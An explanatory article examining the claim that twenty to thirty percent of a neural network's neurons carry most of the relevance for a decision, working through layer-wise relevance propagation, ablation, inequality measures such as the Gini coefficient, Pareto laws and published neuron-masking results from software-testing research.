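# Do a few neurons dominate a neural network's decisions? The evidence on how relevance is concentrated

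## What the claim says, and what relevance means

An artificial neural network computes its output with many small units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number. People who study these networks often say that about twenty to thirty percent of the neurons account for most of the "relevance" for a decision. This matters to engineers who want to know which neurons they can remove to make a network smaller or faster, and to people who test or explain networks and want to know which neurons to examine.

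The trouble is that "carry most of the relevance" can mean at least three different things:

- *Unequal scores.* Some procedure gives every neuron a score for its contribution to an output, and a minority of neurons holds most of the total.
- *Causation.* That minority produces the decision. Take those neurons away and the decision changes; take the others away and it mostly doesn't.
- *A fixed minority.* The same neurons come out on top whatever the input.

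Evidence that a few neurons dominate on one input doesn't show that the same few dominate across all inputs. Imagine a network with ten neurons and five kinds of input, where each kind uses its own pair of neurons and the two share the relevance equally. On any single input, 20 percent of the neurons hold all of the relevance. Averaged over all five kinds, every neuron holds 10 percent. An engineer who looked at one input and deleted the eight idle neurons would remove every neuron the network uses for the other four kinds.

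A neuron's relevance score also isn't enough to tell whether removing the neuron would change the decision. If an image classifier's output for "dog" is far higher than its output for "cat", the answer may still be "dog" after the highest-scoring neurons are removed. Removing even one low-scoring neuron may change the answer if the two outputs are nearly equal.

### What counts as a neuron

*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron as a computing unit that applies a nonlinear function to its inputs and passes the result to neurons in the next layer. That result is the neuron's activation. A common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number set by training, and the receiving neuron multiplies the incoming activation by it. A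 layer is a set of neurons at the same stage of the computation. The input layer holds the raw data, such as pixels, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers lie between them. In a classifier, the output layer has one neuron per class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position. Researchers call this grid a channel and often count it as a single neuron. A 14-by-14 channel contains 196 numbers, so the meaning of "twenty percent of the neurons" depends on whether one counts channels or individual numbers.

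Language models are instead built as a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which relates the words of the text to one another, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which transforms the representation of each word separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as a row or column of such a matrix. In most work on language models, "neurons" refers only to the hidden units of these feed-forward layers and excludes attention.

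### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance is a score for how much a neuron contributed to one output on one input. Any procedure that assigns such scores is an attribution method. The technical sense of "relevance" used here comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to show which pixels led a classifier to its answer, but the method also scores every hidden neuron in the process.

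LRP first runs the network forwards as usual and takes the output score as the total relevance to hand out. It then works backwards. Every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k .$$

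The fraction is $j$'s part of everything that arrived at $k$. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) puts the intuition simply: a neuron is relevant if it contributes to neurons that are relevant themselves. Since every neuron hands on exactly what it received, the relevances in each layer add up to the output score. This is the conservation property. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, so that it never becomes zero, and special rules deal with constant terms in the network.)

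A tiny network shows what the rule does. Two hidden neurons have activations 2 and 1, and their weights to the single output neuron are 3 and −2. They supply 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2, so the output is 4. The relevances are

$$R_1=\frac{6}{4}\times 4=6,\qquad R_2=\frac{-2}{4}\times 4=-2 .$$

The two neurons' relevances sum to the output, 4, as conservation requires. The first neuron's relevance is 150 percent of the output, and the second's is minus 50 percent. Negative relevance is evidence against the answer. If the second neuron's weight were −5.9 instead of −2, the two contributions would nearly cancel, the output would be 0.1, and the first neuron's relevance would be 6,000 percent of it.

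Tracing relevance back one more step shows how an active input can end up with zero relevance. Suppose two inputs feed the original pair of hidden neurons. Input A supplies 1.5 of the first neuron's activation and 0.25 of the second's, and input B supplies 0.5 and 0.75. From the first neuron's relevance of 6, A gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5. From the second neuron's −2, A gets −0.5 and B gets −1.5. In total, A has relevance 4. B has relevance 0, although it was active, because its support for the answer through the first neuron cancels its opposition through the second.

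Conservation does not determine how concentrated the scores are. Bach and colleagues state that many different ways of sharing out relevance satisfy it, and they give an example of a bad one, which divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the two-neuron network, this rule gives scores of 3 and 1. The sum is still 4, but the leading neuron holds 75 percent of it instead of 150 percent, and the neuron that lowered the output gets a positive score. The same network on the same input can therefore look more or less concentrated depending on the rule.

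*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs but divides the scores in each layer by their total, so that they sum to 1 and neurons in different layers can be compared. The two hidden neurons then have relevance 1.5 and −0.5. These scores add up as probabilities do, except that they can be negative or exceed 1. Anyone who wants to speak of a neuron's "share" in the ordinary sense must first decide what to do with the negative scores.

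Relevance also differs from two quantities that are easier to compute. A neuron's activation is how strongly it fires, but as Gerasimou and colleagues point out, a strongly firing neuron may be raising the score of a wrong class. Sensitivity, the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, measures how much a small change in its activation would change the output. If the second neuron in the example had an activation of 0.01, it would contribute almost nothing (−0.02), but the output would be as sensitive to it as before.

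### Activation times gradient

In language models the usual score multiplies these two quantities together. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in this form, where $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ the probability that the model gives to an answer:

$$s=n\times\frac{\partial P}{\partial n}.$$

The score $s$ is a first-order Taylor estimate of how far $P$ would fall if the neuron's activation $n$ were zero. If $P$ were linear in $n$, the fall would be exactly the slope times $n$, which is $s$. The two-neuron network's output is linear in each activation, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2, the same as under LRP.

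The approximation can be badly wrong for probabilities, though, because they don't change linearly with the activations. If the output of 4 is passed through the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns outputs into probabilities, $P$ is about 0.98, and the curve is nearly flat there. Activation times gradient gives the first neuron a score of 0.11. But setting that neuron to zero would change the output to −2 and the probability to 0.12, a fall of 0.86, which is eight times what the score predicts. The second neuron gets −0.04, and setting it to zero would raise the probability by less than 0.02. The first neuron's score is three times the size of the second's, but its actual effect is more than fifty times as large. The scores understate how concentrated the causation is in this example, but they could just as well overstate it in a network with many spare neurons.

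A more careful method, conductance, adds up the gradient along a path from a reference activation to the actual one instead of taking it at a single point. For one neuron moved on its own, that sum recovers the true fall of 0.86, but it requires many more gradient computations.

Even the crude version works better than looking at activations alone. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared several scores for finding groups of neurons behind particular behaviours. Every score that used a gradient gave substantially better coverage than the three that used only activations.

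### Ablation

To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the network again to see what changes. Ablation intervenes on the network, so it gives direct evidence about causation, which a score does not. DeepMind (2018) illustrated ablation with a small network whose output changed little when one or two neurons were deleted, but changed a lot when most of them were.

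The effect of replacing a neuron's activation depends on the replacement value. Suppose the two-neuron network answers "yes" whenever its output is above zero. Setting the first neuron to zero gives an output of −2, so the answer flips to "no". If that neuron's average activation is 1.8, replacing its activation with the average gives an output of 3.4, and the answer stays "yes". Both results are correct, but they differ because setting the neuron to zero removes everything it supplies, while using the average removes only what is special about this input.

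Researchers score neurons mainly because ablating them one at a time takes a separate run for each neuron, and a large language model has millions. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the same routine in work on factual knowledge, social bias, languages and cultures. Researchers score all the neurons, select the top $k$, and intervene on those to check that they matter. This is a sensible way to find important neurons but a poor way to count them, because the researcher picks $k$.

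### Where the "twenty to thirty percent" comes from

The figure has no single source. The general idea is older than the figure and has circulated with quite different numbers. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) used brute-force pruning to remove about 90 percent of the neurons in a very small network with little increase in error, and concluded that learning is not evenly distributed over a network's neurons. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) makes the same point, that some subsets of units preserve a network's function far better than others, but gives no percentage. Gerasimou and colleagues select a fixed number of top neurons, which they call "core contributors" to decisions.

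The closest matches come from two engineering fields. In software testing, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, selected the neurons in each layer whose relevance adds up to 80 percent of the output score. These made up between 13 and 52 percent of a layer on average, depending on the network. In research on making models run faster, Song and colleagues found that 17, 26 and 75 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of activations in three language models, but they counted how often neurons fire, not what the firing contributes. "Twenty to thirty percent" falls within both ranges, and it looks like a rounded recollection of results like these, influenced by the 80/20 rule.

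That rule is the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule, which says that 20 percent of causes produce 80 percent of effects. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (Hippeläinen, 2026) traces it to Vilfredo Pareto's observation about the distribution of wealth, which people later extended to word frequencies, scientific output and much else. The paper also shows why some such rule nearly always turns up. If we rank the items from largest to smallest and add up their shares, the running total climbs from 0 to 100 percent, so at some point the top $p$ percent must hold exactly $100-p$ percent. If all items are equal, that point is 50/50, and any inequality moves it towards 80/20 or beyond. The 80/20 split itself has no special mathematical status.

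Scores can split 80/20 without following a Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed curve that shares its name with the Pareto principle (the 80/20 rule). If one neuron in five has a score of 4 and the rest have 0.25, the top fifth holds exactly 80 percent of the total, but there are only two different scores and no tail. The largest score here is 16 times the smallest, which is the lowest ratio that can produce an 80/20 split. For a 70/30 split, the lowest ratio is about 5.4 to 1.

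The comparison with wealth has other weaknesses. Hippeläinen's argument assumes that no item is negative, but relevance often is, and a neuron with negative relevance is most like a household in debt. A household's wealth also changes little from day to day, while a neuron's relevance can change completely from one image to the next. Finally, the causal version of the claim about neurons is a prediction about what happens when the most relevant ones are removed, whereas a table of household wealth isn't meant to predict what would happen if the richest fifth disappeared.

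## How concentration is measured, and how much is to be expected anyway

The tools economists use to measure wealth inequality also work for neurons, provided that no score is negative. In a layer of $n$ neurons with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, a neuron's share is its score divided by the total, $s_i=r_i/\sum_j r_j$. Every measure of concentration summarises these shares.

### The Lorenz curve, the top share and the Gini coefficient

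Rank the neurons from the lowest share to the highest and keep a running total. If $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest share, the total after $k$ neurons is

$$L\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)} .$$

The plot of $L$ against $k/n$ is the Lorenz curve. It is a straight diagonal if all the scores are equal and sags below the diagonal otherwise. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, draw it for the five values 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. These add up to 17, so the curve rises to 6, 12, 24 and 41 percent over the first four values and reaches 100 percent at the last.

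The top share, $T(p)=1-L(1-p)$, is the share of the total that comes from the highest-scoring fraction $p$ of the neurons. For the five values, the top 20 percent is a single neuron, which accounts for 10/17 of the total, or 59 percent.

A top share is only one point on the curve, so very different layers can have the same top share. Suppose the top fifth of neurons holds 80 percent of the relevance in each of two large layers. In one, those neurons might divide the 80 percent equally, with the other neurons sharing the rest. In the other, a single neuron might hold 60 percent, two-fifths of the neurons might divide the remaining 40 percent equally, and all the others might have none.

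The Gini coefficient uses the whole curve. It is twice the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, which for $n$ scores comes to

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all $n$ neurons have equal relevance and $1-1/n$ if one neuron has all of it. The five values have a Gini of 0.47. The two layers with the same 80/20 split have Ginis of 0.60 and 0.84, the lowest and highest values that such a split allows.

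### The effective number of neurons

If 20 neurons share all the relevance equally and the rest have none, it is natural to say that the decision rests on 20 neurons. The effective number extends this way of counting to unequal shares. Two versions are common:

$$N_1=\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\Big),\qquad N_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

$N_1$ is the exponential of the Shannon entropy (neurons with a share of zero drop out of the sum), and $N_2$ is the inverse of the sum of squared shares. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* presents both as members of one family. Ecologists use this family to count species, and political scientists use $N_2$ to calculate the effective number of parties. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains that a value of $u$ means the collection is as diverse as one with $u$ equally abundant species. $N_2$ gives more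 weight to the largest shares, so it is never higher than $N_1$. For the five values above, $N_1$ is 3.3 and $N_2$ is 2.5.

Unlike the Gini, the effective number grows with a layer's width even when the pattern of scores stays the same. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes the replication principle, by which pooling two collections with the same distribution and no types in common doubles the effective number. A layer twice as wide with the same pattern of scores therefore has twice as many effective neurons, so dividing the effective number by $n$ makes layers of different widths comparable.

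### Which measures behave sensibly

Engineers call a set of numbers "sparse" if a few of them hold most of the total, and they have invented dozens of ways to measure this. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen against six requirements, most of them borrowed from the economics of inequality. For neurons, the requirements are as follows:

- *Robin Hood.* Moving some score from a high neuron to a low one, without making the rich one the poorer of the two, lowers the measure.
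- *Scaling.* Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing.
- *Rising Tide.* Adding the same positive amount to every score lowers the measure.
- *Cloning.* Adding an identical copy of the whole set changes nothing.
- *Bill Gates.* Once one neuron's score is high enough, raising it further raises the measure.
- *Babies.* Adding a neuron with a score of zero raises the measure.

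Only the Gini coefficient meets all six. Counting the zeros fails Robin Hood, because it gives the same result for the scores 0, 1, 3, 5 as for 0, 2, 3, 4. Counting the scores below a small threshold has the same defect, and the result also depends on the threshold. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning. It equals $(\sqrt n-\sqrt{N_2})/(\sqrt n-1)$, so it is $N_2$ on another scale.

Shannon entropy does worst in their table, meeting none of the six. This result doesn't apply to $N_1$, because Hurley and Rickard compute the entropy from squared values, and their formula rises as the values become more equal, when a measure of sparsity should fall. With plain shares, a Robin Hood transfer always raises $N_1$, as it should, and scaling never changes it.

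The Babies requirement matters most for neural networks, because many of them contain neurons that are silent on a given input. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, with a Gini of 0.50 and an effective number of 655. Adding 1,000 silent neurons raises the Gini to 0.75, even though the original neurons contribute exactly as before. The effective number stays at 655 but falls from 66 to 33 percent of the layer. Anyone who reports a percentage of neurons therefore has to say whether the denominator includes silent ones.

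### What a Pareto law predicts

In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent $a$ and lowest score $m$, the fraction of neurons that score above $x$ is $(m/x)^a$. Doubling $x$ always divides this fraction by the same number, $2^a$, however large $x$ already is. The top fraction $p$ begins where $(m/x)^a=p$, at $x=m\,p^{-1/a}$. The part of the total above any point $x$ is $(m/x)^{a-1}$, so the top share is

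$$T(p)=p^{\,1-1/a}.$$

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* both derive this formula. It holds only for $a$ above 1, because at lower exponents the average is infinite and the largest scores swallow nearly everything. For an 80/20 split, $0.2^{\,1-1/a}$ must equal 0.8, which gives $a\approx1.16$. (Many papers quote the exponent of the density instead, which is one higher. That is why *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives 2.16 for the same split.)

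The 80/20 split holds only for a Pareto distribution with one particular exponent $a$. With $a=1.1$, the top 20 percent of scores hold about 86 percent of the total. With $a=3$, the tail is still heavy, but the top 20 percent hold only 34 percent, slightly less than they would if the scores were spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

A Pareto law also predicts much more than an 80/20 split, because its pattern repeats at every scale. If the top 20 percent of neurons hold 80 percent of the total, then the top fifth of that group, 4 percent of all neurons, hold 80 percent of that 80 percent, or 64 percent of the total. Taleb and Douady continue this calculation and find that the top 1 percent hold about 53 percent.

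### What ordinary distributions give

How concentrated would the scores be if nothing special were going on? For any distribution with density $f$ and average $\mu$, the top share is

$$T(p)=\frac1\mu\int_{x_p}^{\infty}x f(x)\,dx,$$

where $x_p$ is the score that a fraction $p$ of the neurons exceed. The exponential distribution makes an easy example. If its average is 1, a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the scores lie above $x$, so the top fraction $p$ starts at $x_p=-\ln p$. The integral is $(x_p+1)e^{-x_p}$, which equals $p(1-\ln p)$. For $p=0.2$ that is 0.52: the top fifth hold 52 percent.

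The table gives the same calculation for several distributions in the limit of many neurons. Here $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that it falls below $x$. A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The effective number is $N_1$.

| Distribution of scores | $T(p)$ | Top 1% hold | Top 20% hold | Top 30% hold | Gini | Effective number, % of neurons |
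|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | $p$ | 1% | 20% | 30% | 0 | 100 |
| Uniform from zero to a maximum | $1-(1-p)^2$ | 2% | 36% | 51% | 0.33 | 82 |
| Absolute value of a normal variable | $e^{-z_{p/2}^2/2}$ | 4% | 44% | 58% | 0.41 | 75 |
| Exponential | $p(1-\ln p)$ | 6% | 52% | 66% | 0.50 | 66 |
| Lognormal, $\sigma=1$ | $\Phi(1-z_p)$ | 9% | 56% | 68% | 0.52 | 61 |
| Half silent, the rest exponential | $2p(1-\ln 2p)$ for $p\le\tfrac12$ | 10% | 77% | 91% | 0.75 | 33 |
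| Lognormal, $\sigma=1.68$ | $\Phi(1.68-z_p)$ | 26% | 80% | 88% | 0.77 | 24 |
| Pareto, $a=1.16$ | $p^{0.139}$ | 53% | 80% | 85% | 0.76 | 1.4 |

If "most of the relevance" means more than half, the top 30 percent of neurons hold most of it in every row except the one where all scores are equal. Even when scores are drawn from a uniform distribution, the top 30 percent hold just over half. The claim that 30 percent of neurons carry most of the relevance is therefore not very informative unless "most" is given a number.

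The exponential row is a reasonable model of pure chance, because shares follow this pattern when a fixed total is divided among the neurons and every possible division is equally likely. LRP distributes a fixed total in each layer, so the top fifth of neurons having 52 percent of it is no evidence of anything beyond a random division (leaving negative scores aside for now).

An 80/20 split is more concentrated than an exponential distribution, but adding silent neurons, which have zero relevance, is enough to produce one. If half the neurons are silent and relevance is exponentially distributed among the rest, the top fifth of all neurons hold 77 percent of it. If 54 percent are silent, the top fifth hold 80 percent. Silent neurons are common in networks that use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. The half-silent mixture has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, close to the 0.76 of the 80/20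 Pareto law, but it doesn't have a heavy tail. So a finding that 20 to 30 percent of neurons hold most of the relevance, or even 80 percent of it, does not establish a power law.

Hippeläinen reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. For profiles of 100 to 100,000 items, the balance falls between 26/74 and 15/85 if the profile is exponential, and between 29/71 and 20/80 if it is normal. These splits are more unequal than those in the corresponding rows of the table because Hippeläinen uses the exponential or bell curve itself as the ranked list of gains. In the exponential case, each item is therefore smaller than the one before by a fixed factor. Scores *drawn* from an exponential distribution balance at about 32/68, however many there are. Only data can show which model fits neurons better, but neither needs a power law. In six real data sets that Hippeläinen treated as pure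 power laws, including word counts and the intensity of wars, between 2 and 15 percent of the items balanced the rest, which is more extreme than 80/20.

The last three rows have nearly the same 80/20 split and Gini, but they differ at the very top. The best 1 percent of neurons hold 10 percent of the total in the half-silent layer, 26 percent under the lognormal and 53 percent under the Pareto law. In a layer of 100,000 neurons, the effective number would be about 33,000 in the half-silent case and typically around 12,000 under the Pareto law. The table's 1.4 percent is the limit for infinitely many neurons, which a Pareto law with such a low exponent approaches very slowly. The lower half of the neurons hold nothing in the half-silent layer but 9 percent of the total under the Pareto law, which matters to anyone who wants to delete them.

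Assuming a Pareto law from an 80/20 split and calculating the rest is therefore risky. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that, for wealth, a quantity calculated from the assumed law may agree with the data much less well than direct tests of the law do. Inferring from 80/20 that 1 percent of the neurons hold half the relevance would be wrong by a factor of five if half the layer were simply silent.

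### How to test for a power law

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that the traditional test for a power law doesn't work. The test, which they trace back to Pareto's work on wealth, is to plot the distribution of the scores on logarithmic axes and see whether the points look straight. A power law's density is proportional to $x^{-(a+1)}$, which is a straight line with slope $-(a+1)$ on those axes, so the researcher reads the exponent off the slope.

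A power law gives a straight line on a log-log plot, but other distributions can also look straight over a limited range. Samples of 100 numbers each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution all produced roughly straight plots. The slope can also be badly off. For 10,000 numbers with a true density exponent of 2.5, a line through the histogram gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the choice of bins. A line through the ranked values came close to the true exponent, but it still couldn't show whether the numbers followed a power law. A high correlation doesn't show this either, because data from other distributions can produce one too.

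Their alternative has three steps.

1. *Fit the tail.* Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, so the researcher first needs a starting point $x_{\min}$. For each candidate, the best exponent for the $m$ scores above it is $\hat a=m\big/\sum_i\ln(x_i/x_{\min})$. The researcher keeps the starting point for which the fitted curve is closest to the data, with distance defined as the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions.
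2. *Test the fit.* A computer generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits each one afresh and records its distance from its own fit. If no more than 10 percent of them lie further from their fits than the real data do, the power law is ruled out.
3. *Compare it with rivals.* Passing the test means only that a power law is plausible. The researcher then asks how probable the same data are under a lognormal, an exponential and other candidates, and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

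Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets that people had believed to follow power laws. Seven failed step 2, including the net worth of the 400 richest Americans, which weakens the comparison when people say that relevance follows a power law "like wealth". The other 17 passed, but only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* was a convincing power law once they had considered the alternatives. They could rule out the lognormal, the hardest alternative to exclude, for only one of the 24.

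This test is hard to apply to neurons. With about 100 data points, it can't reject a power law even when the data are exponential, and estimating $x_{\min}$ reliably takes about 1,000 points in the tail alone. A layer of 500 neurons has only 100 in its top fifth. Pooling scores from many inputs gives more data points, but the test assumes they are independent, and they aren't, because the same neurons produce all of them.

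There is little direct evidence on networks. Oprisa and Toth (2017), in *Criticality & Deep Learning I*, looked by eye for straight lines in plots from three small networks that they had trained on photographs. They plotted the neurons' total outgoing weights, how often single neurons fired, and how often whole layers repeated the same firing pattern, none of which is a measure of relevance. They found a power law only in the firing patterns of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and none in the feed-forward or convolutional network. A straight line is necessary but not sufficient for a power law, so their negative results are stronger evidence than the positive one.

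Better tests exist for a related question, which is how much each training document influenced a language model's answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) fits straight lines to the 500 most influential documents on logarithmic axes, the practice Clauset and colleagues warn about. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) instead compares several kinds of tail by maximum likelihood, and finds that a power law fits best for most queries. That comparison covers only the top 500 of about 5 million sequences. The top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query, which is nearly the full range between the table's half-silent row and its Pareto row. If neurons vary as much from input to input, no single distribution will describe them.

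### Negative relevance and the missing total

The discussion so far assumed that relevance scores are zero or more, but they are often negative. Suppose ten neurons have relevances of 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, −5 and −7. The positive scores add up to 23 and the negative ones to −18, so the output is 5. What share do the top two neurons hold?

- Out of the net total, the two highest scores hold 16/5, or 320 percent.
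- Out of the positive relevance, they hold 16/23, or 70 percent.
- If the sign doesn't count, the top two are 10 and −7, and they hold 17/41, or 41 percent.

The number of neurons needed to reach 80 percent varies just as much. It takes one neuron out of ten for the net total, three for the positive relevance and six for the absolute values. A paper that reports how many neurons "account for 80 percent of the relevance" without defining the total could mean any of these three totals.

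The net total is the worst of the three denominators for measuring inequality, because positive and negative relevances cancel, and the problem grows with the size of the layer. If 10,000 relevances follow a standard normal distribution, the positive ones add up to about 4,000, but the net total is typically only about 100 above or below zero. The top fifth's "share" is then thousands of percent, and its sign is random. The net total is still the natural one for checking the arithmetic, because LRP conserves it.

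Positive relevance is suited to finding which neurons supported the answer, and absolute relevance to finding which neurons mattered in either direction. *Support or Magnitude?* (Le, 2026) computes an effective number from positive relevance for language models. Hurley and Rickard's requirements assume absolute values.

The choice affects the result even when the scores are pure noise. If relevances follow a normal curve around zero, the top 20 and 30 percent of neurons hold 44 and 58 percent of the absolute relevance, as in the table. If we count only the positive scores but keep all the neurons in the denominator, about half the neurons count as zero and the shares rise to 70 and 87 percent. Discarding the negative scores is therefore enough to produce something close to the famous pattern. ReLU also sets negative values to zero, so the activations of an untrained layer with random weights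 can show the pattern too.

### Pooling layers and averaging inputs

Researchers usually combine scores from many layers or inputs into one figure. The way they combine them can make relevance look more or less concentrated than it is.

Pooling different groups of neurons tends to create concentration. Taleb and Douady prove that the top share of a pooled set is at least as high, on average, as the weighted average of the top shares of its parts. For example, a network could have one layer of 100 neurons and another of 900, each with a total relevance of 1 shared equally among its neurons. Neither layer is concentrated, but each neuron scores 0.01 in the narrow layer and only about 0.0011 in the wide one. The top fifth of the network (200 neurons) therefore consists of the entire narrow layer and 100 neurons from the wide one, and it holds 56 percent of the total relevance. Since LRP gives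 every layer the same total, ranking all of a network's neurons together favours the narrow layers.

If the tail is heavy, measured concentration tends to rise with sample size. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto law with $a=1.1$, for which the true share of the top 1 percent is 66 percent. The average measured share was 41 percent in samples of 1,000, 58 percent in samples of a million, and still only 61 percent in samples of 100 million. Small samples usually miss the rare, very large values that make up much of the total. If relevance followed such a law, it would look more concentrated in a large network than in a small one, even if the law were the same for both. The bias shrinks quickly as the exponent rises, and it is weaker for the top 20 percent than for the top 1 percent.

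Averaging the same neurons over many inputs works the other way and hides concentration, as it did in the ten-neuron network described earlier. This can happen even if no neuron is ever idle. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the network recognises five classes. For each class, a different group of 20 neurons holds 80 percent of the relevance, or 4 percent each, and the other 80 neurons share the remaining 20 percent, or 0.25 percent each. On any single class the Gini is 0.60 and the effective number is about 44. Now average over the classes. Every neuron belongs to the leading group once and to the rest four times, so its average share is

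$$\frac{4+4\times0.25}{5}=1\text{ percent}.$$

The average is uniform. Its Gini is 0, its effective number is 100, and the top 20 percent of neurons hold 20 percent of the relevance, even though every class relies heavily on a fifth of the neurons.

To avoid this, a researcher can measure the concentration on each input first and then average the results. This average is always at least as high as the concentration of the averaged shares, because the neurons that rank highest overall can't hold more on any one input than that input's own top neurons do. If the two figures are close, much the same neurons lead on every input. If the averaged shares are much less concentrated, as in the example, the leading neurons change with the input.

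This guarantee holds only when no share is negative. Suppose ten neurons each have a relevance of size 1 on every input. Two are always positive, and the other eight switch sign from one input to the next. The absolute scores are equal on every input, but in the signed average the eight cancel to zero, so two of the ten neurons appear to hold all the relevance.

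## Relevance scores in image classifiers and language models

The most direct count of how many neurons account for a given part of a decision comes from software testing. Testers want to know which paths through a program's code their tests have run, and Xie and colleagues wanted an equivalent for neural networks. Their method, Neuron Path Coverage, uses LRP to find the most relevant neurons in every layer for each image. These neurons form the image's "critical decision path", and the method measures how much these paths vary across a set of test images. To build the paths, they had to decide how many neurons to include, and they published those numbers.

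### How many neurons it takes

Xie and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by their relevance to the predicted class, then added up the positive relevance scores, starting with the highest, until the sum exceeded a fraction α of the output score. The table gives the average percentage of a layer's neurons needed to exceed that threshold in five networks that each choose among ten classes.

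| Network and images | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| 12-layer network, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20.9% | 27.2% | 36.3% | 63.4% |
| VGG16, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10.2% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 33.8% |
| AlexNet, house numbers (SVHN) | 23.0% | 29.6% | 38.2% | 64.6% |
| VGG16, ten classes of ImageNet photographs | 41.1% | 51.9% | 65.9% | 98.8% |

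At α = 0.8, two of the five networks need 20 to 30 percent of their neurons, two need only about 13 percent, and one needs more than half. VGG16 appears twice, and one of its results is nearly four times the other, so the percentage doesn't depend on a network's design alone.

Setting α = 1 doesn't select every neuron, because the target is the output score, which is what remains after negative relevance cancels some of the positive. In the earlier example of ten relevances, the top neuron's relevance alone exceeded the output, so the rule would stop after selecting that neuron. Neurons with zero relevance are also left out, however high α is. Either effect could explain why a third of the neurons is enough for the digit network, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

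There is less doubt about VGG16 on ImageNet. The rule had to take 98.8 percent of the neurons, so nearly all of them had positive relevance and there was hardly any negative relevance to cancel it. α is therefore a share of the positive relevance in this network, and 80 percent of that relevance is spread over 52 percent of the neurons. Random draws from an exponential distribution would be more concentrated, with 44 percent of the neurons holding 80 percent of the total.

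The widths also allow a rough test of whether relevance follows a Pareto law. Under a Pareto law with tail exponent $a$, the fraction of neurons needed to reach a share α is proportional to $\alpha^{a/(a-1)}$. With the exponent that gives an 80/20 split, raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 should multiply the number of selected neurons by about six in a very wide layer and by about three in a layer of 500. In the five networks, it multiplied them by 1.6 to 1.85. An exponential distribution without negative relevance gives 1.76. The measured factors are averages over many layers and images, so they can't establish that relevance is exponentially distributed, but they are well below what the 80/20 Pareto law predicts.

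DeepImportance, the earlier testing method by Gerasimou and colleagues, also ranks neurons with LRP, but it can't give a comparable figure because it takes a fixed number of top neurons from a single layer. It groups these neurons' activations on the training images into clusters and checks how many clusters a set of tests reaches. When Xie and colleagues ran it for comparison, they used 12 neurons from the layer before the output.

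### What happened when the selected neurons were masked

Xie and colleagues checked their selections by masking neurons (setting their activations to zero). They masked either the selected neurons in every layer at once or all the others, and counted how many predictions changed. They also sorted each layer's selected neurons by relevance, split them into fifths, and masked one fifth at a time. The first two columns of results are for α = 0.8. For the fifths, they used a separate α for each network, between 0.7 and 0.9.

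| Network | All selected neurons | All other neurons | Top fifth of the selected | Bottom fifth of the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer, MNIST | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% | 49.0% |
| 12-layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.5% | 97.9% | 22.6% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 100% | 1.2% | almost 100% | 16.0% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 99.8% | 13.9% | 73.2% | 6.2% |

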